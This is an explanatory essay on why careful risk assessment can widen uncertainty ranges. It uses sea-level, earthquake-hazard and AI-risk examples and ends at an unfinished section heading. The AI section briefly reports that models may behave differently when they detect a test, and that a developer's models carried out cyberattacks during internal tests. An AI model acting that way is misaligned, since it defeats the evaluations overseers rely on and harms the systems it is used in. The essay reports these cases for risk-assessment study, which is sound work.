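# Why rigorous AI risk assessment may widen uncertainty, and how to decide anyway

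## What a risk range states and how AI risk is assessed

A risk assessment estimates how likely some harm is and how bad it would be. Since nobody knows the exact figure, the assessor usually reports a range. Further research sometimes widens that range, though most people expect it to shrink. This happened in earthquake studies for the Swiss nuclear plants and for the Yucca Mountain waste site in Nevada, and it has happened more than once in climate science. Something similar is now happening in the assessment of advanced AI systems.

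In 2013, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gave a likely range of 6 to 35 cm for how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level by 2100 if emissions stayed high. Five years later, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues put much the same question to 22 experts at two-day workshops in the United States and Britain, and gave more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. Their 2019 paper, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, reported that the top of the likely range under the IPCC's scenario was now 94 cm.

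By then, glaciologists had better models and more observations, and they had begun to include processes that could speed up ice loss, such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs in Antarctica. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a later paper on the same survey, describes considerable advances in understanding and a clearer recognition of how poorly the models predict.

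The two ranges are not directly comparable. The IPCC worked towards a consensus, and one of the newer study's authors argued in Resources' *Iceman Cometh* that people who have to agree settle on the likely middle and neglect the extremes. Some of the widening may therefore come from how the experts were asked, but probably not all of it, because uncertainty had also grown substantially since a survey of experts that the study's lead author ran shortly before the IPCC report. A coastal engineer with both ranges would want to know whether the newer one is closer to the truth or only more cautious, and what to build if it never narrows.

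### Reading a range

A stated range is an interval together with the probability that the assessor attaches to it. The experts' figures for 2100, in a world 5 °C warmer than before industrialisation, show how the parts fit:

| Figure | Ice-sheet contribution by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 5th fractile | 7 cm |
| 17th fractile | 22 cm |
| 50th fractile (median) | 51 cm |
| Mean | 67 cm |
| 83rd fractile | 112 cm |
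| 95th fractile | 178 cm |

A fractile is a value below which a stated share of the probability lies. The experts put 5 percent of the probability below 7 cm and 95 percent below 178 cm, so the interval from 7 to 178 cm holds 90 percent. The median splits the probability in half. The mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by probability. Here it is higher than the median because a small chance of a very large rise raises the mean without changing the median.

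The same beliefs give a range of 22 to 112 cm (90 cm wide) at 66 percent probability and 7 to 178 cm (171 cm wide) at 90 percent. Anyone who compares one study's 66 percent range with another's 90 percent range will therefore see a widening that hasn't happened. Strictly, widening means that a later assessment gives a wider range for the same quantity at the same probability.

### Chance, ignorance and the choice of model

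Analysts classify uncertainty by its source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could in principle reduce it. Aleatory variability is variation that the chosen model treats as chance. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a US National Academies review of methods for estimating earthquake hazard, explains that the split depends on the model an analyst picks. It gives the example of a coin toss. Before the toss, uncertainty about the result is due to chance. Once the coin has landed but is hidden under somebody's hand, the uncertainty is due to ignorance, though a sensible gambler would take the same odds in either case.

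In a hypothetical example, a geologist knows little about the ground near a power plant. A simple model assumes that earthquakes strike at random across the region and puts the chance of a damaging one at the plant at 1 in 1,000 a year. Because the model treats all the uncertainty as chance, that figure has no range around it. A more detailed model includes a 10 percent probability that there is an active fault close to the site. If the fault exists, the chance of damage is 1 in 100 a year; if it doesn't, the chance is close to zero. The mean is still 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001), but the median has dropped to about zero and the 95th fractile has risen to 1 in 100. The estimate now has a wide range, even though the geologist's knowledge hasn't changed.

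The National Academies panel therefore warned that a decision based on fractiles, including the median, depends partly on an arbitrary choice of how much detail to model, whereas the mean stays roughly the same. The panel added that planners should still allow for the mean to change if important new information could arrive during a project.

Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether a model or its assumptions are right, rather than about its input values. If an ice-sheet model omits collapsing cliffs, more accurate snowfall figures will not show how much the cliffs matter. Deep uncertainty exists when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. *Sea-level projections representing the deeply uncertain contribution* applies the term to the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, on which expert assessments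 diverge and structural uncertainty is large.

An assessor in that position can give a set or interval of probabilities, called an imprecise probability, instead of a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die with only three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, if the unseen faces are all blank, and at most 4/6, if they all have stars. Lohn prefers the terms Belief, for the strength of the evidence in favour (1/6), and Plausibility, for what remains after subtracting the evidence against (4/6). He warns that when witnesses or experts contradict one another, these two values may no longer work as simple bounds on a probability.

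### Width, disagreement and lost knowledge

A wide range does not by itself show that experts disagree or know less than they did before, though people often read it that way. The geologist's range widened with no change in what was known, and the ice-sheet range widened as scientists learned more.

Experts can disagree widely even when each of them gives a narrow range. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a group of worried forecasters put it at 0.25, 250 times higher. Each group could have been very confident in its figure. Conversely, 22 glaciologists could all agree on a range as wide as 7 to 178 cm. Disagreement can also grow because a field is making progress. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* attributes the growing divergence between sea-level assessments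 in recent decades to advances in modelling and physical understanding.

A single probability conceals how much the forecaster knows. One forecaster may think the evidence settles the matter and assign a weight of 0.25 to catastrophe, 0.75 to no catastrophe and none to ignorance. Another may assign 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.003 to no catastrophe and the remaining 0.996 to ignorance. Both arrive at a probability of 0.25 by Lohn's arithmetic, but a policymaker ought to treat the two forecasts very differently.

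Analysts do sometimes come to know less about a risk. To estimate how much AI helps criminals break into computers, an analyst needs to know how well criminals do without it. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect that baseline to become harder to obtain as attackers work AI into their operations in ways that outsiders cannot see. Analysts would then have less evidence, even if the published range stayed the same. A wider range or a more heated debate does not by itself mean that evidence has been lost.

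### The assessment of AI risk in late 2026

Engineers have estimated the probability that complex machines will fail since the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a nuclear accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. The method works when people can list in advance the ways a machine may fail. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI system in open-ended use, so assessors base their judgement on several kinds of evidence.

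Much of the evidence about AI risk comes from evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers use the results to decide whether a model is capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Government bodies also run tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has built simulated networks for a model to attack. Jackson and colleagues consider such results good evidence that a capability exists but poor evidence of how likely or harmful its use would be. Some tests are also now too easy to distinguish between strong models, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

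Where data are missing, modellers use expert forecasts to fill the gaps, and policymakers use them to judge how seriously to take a danger that has no track record. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how to start with an expert's estimate and use the rules of probability (Bayesian methods) to revise it as test results come in. It also cautions that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure.

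A risk model connects a capability to a harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the modeller takes a scenario such as a cyberattack and estimates how often somebody attempts it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. Historical data supply the figures for a world without AI assistance. Experts then judge how far an AI model with a given test score would raise each figure, and a computer draws many random combinations to produce a range for the yearly damage. The method also allows language models to replace the experts and their estimates to be combined in a plain average, which does not show how far they disagreed.

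Regulators could use such models to set limits, and companies could use them to find out which safeguard matters most, but the work is still largely research. Most current models also have a weakness that directly affects the width of the range: they treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. When Bamber and colleagues asked their experts how the ice-sheet processes might vary together and included the answers, the estimates rose by roughly 15 percent.

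Company risk reports bring together the evidence on one developer's models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issues one every three to six months alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on numbered claims with likelihoods given in words, for instance that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. Misalignment means roughly that a model works towards something its makers would reject. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) sets out the three factors used to calculate its risk: the probability that a given kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. These factors are rated in words such as "low" and "somewhat low", so they cannot be multiplied.

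In February the company rated the risk of a model tampering with the organisation that uses it as "very low", and in August it raised the rating to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to incidents in which the company's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company reasoned that the claims taken together supported "very low", but chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. The two accounts are consistent if the incidents made the company less confident. But a reader who sees only the rating cannot tell whether the central estimate rose or just the upper end of an unstated range. The August report also covered newer and more capable models, so the two ratings do not describe exactly the same risk.

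Outside reviewers check some of this, most prominently METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI-automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Although the reviewers had seen extensive internal data by then, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the evidence the company redacted from the published version had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both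 sides remained significantly uncertain about it.

A safety case supports the narrower decision of whether to use a particular system in a particular setting. The UK's AISI takes its definition from a British defence standard, which defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The developer makes the argument, and a regulator or reviewer can challenge it. A safety case does not produce a probability by itself, so Jackson and colleagues suggest using risk models to supply the numbers.

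Lawmakers have started to ask for AI risk assessments without specifying how to do them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the phrase.

A more careful assessment of AI risk may well produce a wider range than a rough one. Whoever has to act on it then needs to know whether the wider range is more accurate, and what to do if it is still wide when the decision is due. A set of 90 percent ranges is accurate if about nine in ten of them contain the truth. Ranges can fail this test by being too wide as well as too narrow, and a range that covers every possibility doesn't help anyone decide, even though it always contains the truth. However wide the range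 is at the deadline, the engineer must choose a height for the wall, and the company must decide whether to release the model.

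## Why a better analysis can produce a wider range

Good evidence narrows a range on average, though a single result can widen it. This rule holds only within a model that already allows for every possible finding. When assessors find that their model left something out, the range can widen and stay wide for years.

### Surprising evidence

Statisticians measure spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, or by its square root, the standard deviation. By the law of total variance, the variance before a piece of evidence arrives is the sum of two parts:

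variance before = average variance after + variance of the updated means

The last term measures how far the evidence is likely to move the estimate. It can't be negative, so the average variance after seeing the evidence can't exceed the variance before. But that average covers every result the evidence might have had, and a particular result can still raise the variance.

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a system is dangerous. A test sounds an alarm for 95 percent of dangerous systems and 5 percent of safe ones, so an alarm is 19 times as likely if the system is dangerous. An alarm multiplies the inspector's initial odds of 1 to 19 by 19, which makes them even and raises the probability of danger to 50 percent. The variance for a yes-or-no question with probability p is p × (1 − p), so the alarm raises it from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

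If the alarm stays silent, which the inspector should expect 90.5 percent of the time, the suspicion falls to about 0.3 percent and the variance to about 0.003. The average variance after the test is therefore 0.095 × 0.25 + 0.905 × 0.003, or about 0.026, a little more than half the variance before the test. The test is worth running, even though about one time in ten it leaves the inspector much less sure than before.

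A second, independent alarm would raise the suspicion from 50 to 95 percent and bring the variance back down to 0.0475. Hannart, Ghil and colleagues (2013), in *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty*, used the term "disconcerting learning" for cases in which better knowledge increases uncertainty. In their conclusions, which the climatologist Judith Curry (2013) reproduced in *Uncertain future of climate uncertainty*, they attribute it to surprising but inconclusive evidence, and they expect the uncertainty to fall again once further evidence confirms the surprise. They also distinguish it from negative learning, in which beliefs move away from the truth; a range can widen while its centre moves closer to the right answer.

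Whether one result can widen a range depends on the model. In the most familiar textbook case, the unknown quantity and the measurement errors both follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, and the analyst knows how large the errors tend to be. Cook (2026) points out in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* that every new measurement in this case reduces the variance, by an amount that doesn't depend on the value measured. An assessor who adopts that model has therefore assumed, before seeing any data, that no result can widen the range.

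Cook shows that a new observation can increase uncertainty when the data are counts of successes and failures. Suppose an engineer initially considers every failure rate of a component equally likely, watches it pass 18 tests, and then sees it fail the nineteenth. The estimated failure rate rises from 5 to 9.5 percent, and its standard deviation rises from 4.8 to 6.3 percentage points. Cook proves that an event can raise the standard deviation only if the odds against it were longer than 2 to 1. Gelman (2011) gives another case in *Adding more information can make the variance go up*. If a model allows for occasional extreme values, then observing one is evidence that the spread is larger than the analyst thought.

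A reader pointed out in a comment under Cook's post that when evidence comes in small steps, uncertainty rises if the estimate moves towards the longer tail of the distribution and falls if the estimate moves the other way. Estimates of harm often have a long upper tail, as the ice-sheet experts' figures did, so bad news tends to widen the range and good news tends to narrow it.

### Adding a second model

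Suppose a coastal engineer has a model that predicts the highest flood of the coming century will reach 3 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A colleague's model fits past floods equally well but predicts 4 metres, with the same standard deviation. The engineer weights the two models equally.

The law of total variance applies again, with "which model is right" in place of the evidence. The average variance within the models is 0.3² = 0.09. The combined mean is 3.5 metres, and each model's mean lies 0.5 metres from it, so the variance between the models is 0.5² = 0.25. The total variance is 0.34, which gives a combined standard deviation of 0.58 metres, nearly double the earlier 0.3 metres even though neither model has become worse.

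Reducing the two parts takes different kinds of research. *An ensemble-based approach for multi-fidelity emulation and adaptive sampling*, a 2026 paper on combining models, attributes the variance within models to a lack of data and the variance between them to structural disagreement. If the engineer collects enough data to cut each model's standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.1, the combined figure falls only to 0.51. To reduce it much further, the engineer needs observations where the two models' predictions differ, and the paper uses the disagreement between its models to choose where to sample next. The way the analyst groups the assumptions also affects how much variance falls in each part, though it doesn't change the total, as Dustin and Clarke (2024) show in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*.

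A second model can widen the range considerably even if it is given little weight. If the 4-metre model has a weight of only 10 percent, the variance between the models is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Adding this doubles the original variance and raises the standard deviation to 0.42. A second model can also narrow the range. If it too were centred on 3 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and half the weight, the combined standard deviation would drop to 0.22.

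With equal weights, the mixture also has two peaks, one near 3 metres and another near 4. A flood of 3.5 metres, the combined mean, is only about half as likely as one at either peak. The mixture's 5th and 95th percentiles are 2.6 and 4.4 metres, but an engineer who applied the usual multiplier for a normal curve to the combined standard deviation would get 2.5 to 4.5. *Does Bayesian Model Averaging improve polynomial extrapolations?* (2021) warns that the usual conversion from variance to range fails for mixtures.

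Hoeting and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian Model Averaging*, argue that analysts who pick one model and proceed as if it had produced the data become overconfident. In their examples, averaging several models predicted new data better. The 2021 paper on extrapolation reports a case where averaging could not help because every model in the set predicted too low a value. *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis* (2022) describes the possibility that all the models on the list are poor as a well-known concern about the method. Averaging makes the range cover the disagreement among the models that people have thought of, but whether the range then contains the truth about as often as it should has to be tested. *Correctness and Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian TSK Fuzzy Regression* (2026), which builds model uncertainty into its ranges, leaves the question open for that reason.

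### Doubt about the argument itself

An assessment can also be wrong in a way that no model on the list covers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory might be wrong, the model might not fit the problem, or somebody might have slipped in the arithmetic. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, then:

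P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the overall probability. The case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. The total is about 10,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

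A 90 percent range would not show this. If the argument has a 99.9 percent chance of being sound, the 5th and 95th percentiles both stay at one in a billion, and only the mean changes. The 95th percentile would jump to 1 percent if the chance of a flaw rose above 5 percent. An assessor who reports only percentiles can leave out the largest part of the risk.

The last two inputs are guesses, as Ord and his co-authors concede. In their own example they use 1 in 1,000 for both and get about one in a million, so a tenfold change in either guess changes the answer tenfold. They write that few people would claim to know how likely a disaster is if the argument fails.

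They reply that crude figures are enough. One study of biomedical research, after adjusting for how closely journals check their papers, estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. Neither group resembles a team of physicists writing a safety report, and the authors accept that the hard sciences may make fewer errors. But physicists would have to be many orders of magnitude more reliable before a figure of one in a billion could be used without adjustment.

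They also work backwards for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, asking what the unknown inputs would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and someone would need to argue for a figure that low. They apply the formula to their own paper too. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that their method is wrong, a report's estimate of one in a billion still becomes about one in 10 million.

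The reply is a good argument against taking the report's number at face value, because that means assuming the second product is zero, which is also a guess, and a bolder one. But it doesn't show that 1 in 100,000 is a good estimate, since that figure is only as reliable as the 1 percent used to calculate it.

A key analysis in the safety report for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole chain would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing a mistake. The machine had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural particle collisions, but nobody would be alive to observe a planet that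 had not survived. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument makes its estimate unreliable, but the true risk may be smaller than the estimate.

Some experts still quote far smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of a safety analysis for the Geneva collider, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. When an estimate is that small, the chance of an error in the calculation, such as a misplaced minus sign, matters more than anything in the physics.

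A better analysis can reduce this kind of doubt by adding independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the risk drops from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 90 million. Giddings and Mangano's analysis of black holes took a similar approach, using three arguments, with the second and third each serving as a backup in case the one before it failed. The gain disappears if the arguments share an assumption.

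Correcting for the chance that an argument is flawed matters mainly when the estimated probability is tiny. If an assessor puts a risk at 10 percent, a small chance of a flaw barely changes the figure.

### When any result widens the range

In all these examples the analyst assigned a single probability, however rough, to everything. Analysts who use imprecise probabilities can encounter a stranger effect called dilation, in which the range of probabilities widens whatever the evidence turns out to be. Seidenfeld and Wasserman worked out in 1993 which sets of probabilities are prone to it.

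A friend tosses a fair coin out of an observer's sight and then checks whether some event has happened. The observer gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2 and, knowing nothing about the event, gives it the whole interval from 0 to 1. The friend says only whether the two match, meaning that the coin landed heads and the event happened, or the coin landed tails and the event did not happen.

Suppose the event has an unknown probability x. A match occurs if the coin lands heads and the event happens, which has probability x/2, or if the coin lands tails and the event doesn't happen, which has probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2, so the chance of heads given a match is x/2 divided by 1/2, which is x. Given a mismatch, the chance of heads is 1 − x.

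| Assumed chance of the event | Heads, before | Heads, after a match | Heads, after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Because x could be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of heads could be too. The observer began with a probability of exactly 1/2 and now has the widest possible interval. The opposite answer would have led to the same interval.

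The law of total variance still holds in every row. For someone who thought the event 90 percent likely, the variance for heads falls from 0.25 to 0.09 after either answer. Everyone except the person in the middle row becomes more certain, but some now lean toward heads and others toward tails, and the interval covers all their probabilities. The less the observer knows about x beforehand, the wider the interval becomes. If the observer knew that x lay between 0.4 and 0.6, the interval for heads would widen only to that range.

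Critics regard dilation as a sign that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities. The philosopher Roger White, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* sets out, finds it absurd that a match with an unknown event should affect one's view of a fair coin. He adds that an observer who knows in advance that either answer will lead to the interval from 0 to 1 ought to adopt that interval already. Dilation also conflicts with a standard result that free information is worth having before a decision, as Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*. (How to choose between options when the probabilities are intervals is a separate problem.)

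Defenders answer that the match is irrelevant to the coin only if x is exactly 1/2, and the observer has no grounds for assuming that. They also say that an interval is a poor summary of what the observer believes. The observer learns something from either a match or a mismatch, because the two lead to opposite conclusions in each row of the table. The two resulting states of belief look alike only if we reduce each to its endpoints.

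Others place the fault in the method of updating. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, point out that an analyst with imprecise probabilities must choose among several updating rules, each of which rests on an assumption about how the missing information arose. A different rule can cause the reverse problem, where the interval shrinks whatever the evidence is. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, examine whether it would help to change the rule or rule out certain starting beliefs. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) proposes a further layer of probabilities over the set, which largely removes the widening at the top layer, though part of the case rests on a conjecture. Abandoning imprecise probabilities may not be enough, since Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show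 that similar losses of opinion arise in a wider class of theories.

The defenders have the stronger argument about the coin. The original 1/2 came from the symmetry of the set-up and didn't show that the observer knew much about how the coin, the event and the friend's answer were related. A risk assessor faces the same arithmetic with a reading from an instrument of unknown reliability, and the sensible response is to find out how reliable the instrument is.

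### Which causes make the wider range more accurate

Ranges widen for several reasons, and often for more than one at a time.

| Cause of the widening | Is the wider range more accurate? |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty formerly left out | Yes, if the uncertainty is real and the assessor gives it roughly the right size |
| Surprising evidence | Yes for the present, though the old range may have been right for the old evidence |
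| Added models | Usually, if the new model is credible and the models do not share an error |
| Conflicting data | Yes, compared with an average that ignores the conflict |
| Errors, such as double counting | No |

Jackson and colleagues observe that in work on catastrophic AI risk, people dispute both how a disaster would unfold and what numbers to use, yet analysts mostly convey this disagreement through narrative or a set of scenarios. An assessor who expressed it as probabilities would widen the range without any new evidence, as the geologist did.

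Something similar happens when language models reason for longer. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, together with a 90 percent interval. More reasoning hardly changed the best estimate. But compared with medium reasoning, the upper end of the interval was on average 2.7 percentage points higher at maximum reasoning and 1.5 points lower with no reasoning. The models had no web access, so the widening did not come from new evidence. We can't check the answers against an outcome, and Kauk thinks they probably echo the training data, including published surveys of experts.

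When evidence is surprising, the ranges given before and after it can both be accurate. If the inspector's figures are right, 5 percent of all such systems are dangerous, and so are half of those that set off the alarm. It would be a mistake to keep the 5 percent estimate for a system after it sets off the alarm.

An analyst can wrongly narrow the range when data conflict. Suppose two instruments measure the same water level, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and give readings of 3 and 4 metres. The standard formula for combining them gives 3.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.21 metres, smaller than that of either instrument. But if both instruments were as accurate as stated, a gap that large would occur only about 2 percent of the time, so at least one is probably less accurate than stated. If the analyst enlarges both errors until a one-metre gap would be typical, the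 combined standard deviation rises to 0.5 metres.

The width of a range is also an unreliable guide to the amount of evidence when that evidence conflicts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two equally reliable witnesses report on a coin. One says it favours heads, and the other says it favours tails. Someone who has heard both has more evidence than someone who has heard neither, but may be left with just as wide a range.

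Double counting happens when an assessor adds an uncertainty that the inputs already contain. Suppose the two flood modellers had each allowed for the possibility that the other was right, and had each reported the combined mean of 3.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.58. An engineer who then added the variance between the original models again would get a standard deviation of √(0.34 + 0.25), or 0.77 metres. This mistake is easy to make with expert estimates, because experts seldom list what their ranges include. Counting the same evidence twice makes the range too narrow. If two reports are based on the same measurements and the engineer treats them as independent, a standard deviation of 0.3 wrongly shrinks to 0.21.

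## Earthquake hazard studies for nuclear plants

Engineers who design or inspect a nuclear plant have to know how hard the ground under it might shake in earthquakes far rarer than any on record. Codes for ordinary buildings use the shaking that has a 10 percent chance of occurring in 50 years, or about once in 475 years. For nuclear plants, the chance that an earthquake makes any structure or component fail should stay below 1 in 100,000 a year. Renault (2014), in *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants*, explains that the analysis must therefore extend to shaking expected once in 10 million years. Nobody can wait long enough to check such a figure, but seismologists have studied some sites two or three times, so we can see whether their uncertainty ranges grew.

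### From faults to a hazard curve

The usual method, probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, goes back to a 1968 paper by the engineer Allin Cornell. Analysts first map the places where earthquakes can start, as known faults or, where nobody has located the faults, as broad zones. For each source they estimate how often earthquakes occur, how quickly they become rarer as magnitude increases, and the largest magnitude possible.

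Next, analysts need a ground-motion model, which predicts the shaking at a site from an earthquake's magnitude and distance. The model gives a median and a scatter around it, because two earthquakes of the same size and distance can shake a site quite differently. Analysts express the shaking as an acceleration in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. They calculate it separately for fast vibrations, which stress stiff equipment, and for slow ones, which stress tall or flexible structures. If the plant stands on soil, another model converts the motion of the rock below into motion at the surface.

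The calculation then adds up the sources:

yearly frequency of shaking above a = sum over all sources of (earthquakes per year × chance that an earthquake there exceeds a at the site)

In a real study, the second factor is an average over every magnitude and distance possible for the source. An invented site with two sources illustrates the arithmetic more simply. A fault produces a large earthquake once in 500 years, with median shaking of 0.15 g at the site. A nearby zone produces a small earthquake every 50 years, with median shaking of 0.05 g. Shaking varies around these medians with a standard deviation of 0.6 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 1.8.

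Shaking from the large earthquake exceeds 0.3 g only when it is more than twice its median, which happens 12.4 percent of the time. Shaking from the small one has to be more than six times its median, which happens 0.14 percent of the time. The yearly frequency is therefore 0.002 × 0.124 + 0.02 × 0.0014, or about 0.00028, which is once in 3,600 years. Repeating the calculation for other levels of shaking produces a hazard curve, which falls steeply as the shaking gets stronger.

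The analyst may not know which ground-motion model to trust. In a logic tree, each uncertain choice becomes a fork, each branch gets a weight, and each path through the tree produces its own hazard curve. Suppose a second model, with equal weight, predicts twice the shaking from both sources. On that branch, shaking at the site exceeds 0.3 g about once in 600 years. The mean of the two frequencies is about once in 1,000 years, much closer to the pessimistic branch, because that branch's higher frequency makes up most of the average.

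A full logic tree has many paths, each of which produces a hazard curve. At each level of shaking, the analysts sort the curves by height to find the median and other fractiles, and they also calculate the mean. The scatter within a ground-motion model is aleatory variability and affects the shape of every curve, while the spread between curves is epistemic uncertainty.

### Why a wider range raises the design requirement

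Designers usually work from the mean curve or the 84th fractile, and both rise when the curves spread apart, even if the median stays where it was. A simple formula gives the size of the effect on the mean:

R = exp(0.5 k σ²)

R is the mean shaking divided by the median shaking at the same yearly frequency. σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the shaking across the branches. k is the steepness of the hazard curve, so with k = 3, shaking twice as strong is 2³ = 8 times as rare. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) traces a rearranged version of the formula to earlier work by Toro. The formula treats all the uncertainty as if it came from the ground-motion model.

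If k = 3 and σ = 0.69, one standard deviation is a factor of two. A branch that doubles the predicted shaking has the site exceeding any given level 8 times as often as the median branch does, and a branch that halves it, one-eighth as often. These average to about 4, so they don't cancel. The average over the whole bell curve of branches is 8.5. To get back to the median branch's frequency, the designer has to plan for shaking 2.04 times as strong (the cube root of 8.5), so the mean requirement is about double the median one.

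| σ | 95th fractile ÷ 5th fractile | Mean ÷ median, if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.9 | 1.06 |
| 0.33 | 3.0 | 1.18 |
| 0.55 | 6.1 | 1.57 |
| 0.69 | 9.7 | 2.04 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 3.37 |

The middle column assumes that the fractiles follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which Aldama-Bustos and Douglas found to be roughly true in practice.

The mean still hardly depends on how an analyst divides the uncertainty between chance and ignorance, as the National Academies panel said. It rises here because the total uncertainty has grown. An owner who faces a higher mean must build a stronger plant, write a more complicated safety case or accept more risk. If the range is too narrow, however, the plant has less margin than its owner believes.

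### Livermore, EPRI and the SSHAC procedure

This effect caused trouble in the United States in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded by the power industry, each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern states. Cornell compared their estimates in 1992. For a given site the median curves were broadly similar, but Livermore's fractiles were much further apart, reflecting greater uncertainty, so its mean hazard was significantly higher.

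Cornell proposed a stopgap for studies whose spread seemed unreliable. An analyst would estimate the mean by multiplying the study's median by a mean-to-median ratio from better-constrained studies. This is reasonable if one trusts the other studies, but it replaces the site's own uncertainty with uncertainty taken from those studies.

Some of the Livermore ranges were very wide. In the laboratory's revised 1994 figures for the Vogtle plant in Georgia, Aldama-Bustos and Douglas calculate a σ of about 0.9 for peak ground acceleration and 1.2 for slower vibrations. These are roughly double the average of the studies they examined. A σ of 1.2 means the 95th fractile is about 50 times the 5th.

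The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published a remedy in 1997. Its guidelines cover how to choose experts, organise their discussions and turn their views into a logic tree. The aim was to represent the centre, body and range of what informed specialists would believe, so that the result would depend less on who happened to do the work. The guidelines set out four levels:

| Level | Who does the work |
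|---|---|
| 1 | A small team working mainly from published research |
| 2 | A small team that also consults outside specialists |
| 3 | A team that brings specialists together at workshops to debate the data and models |
| 4 | Several experts or teams who each build a model, with a facilitator to integrate them |

The top level costs far more, but it lets analysts check how much the answer depends on the choice of experts. The committee wanted the range to reflect the available knowledge, whether that made it wider or narrower, and neither level 3 nor level 4 requires a wide range.

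### PEGASOS and its refinement

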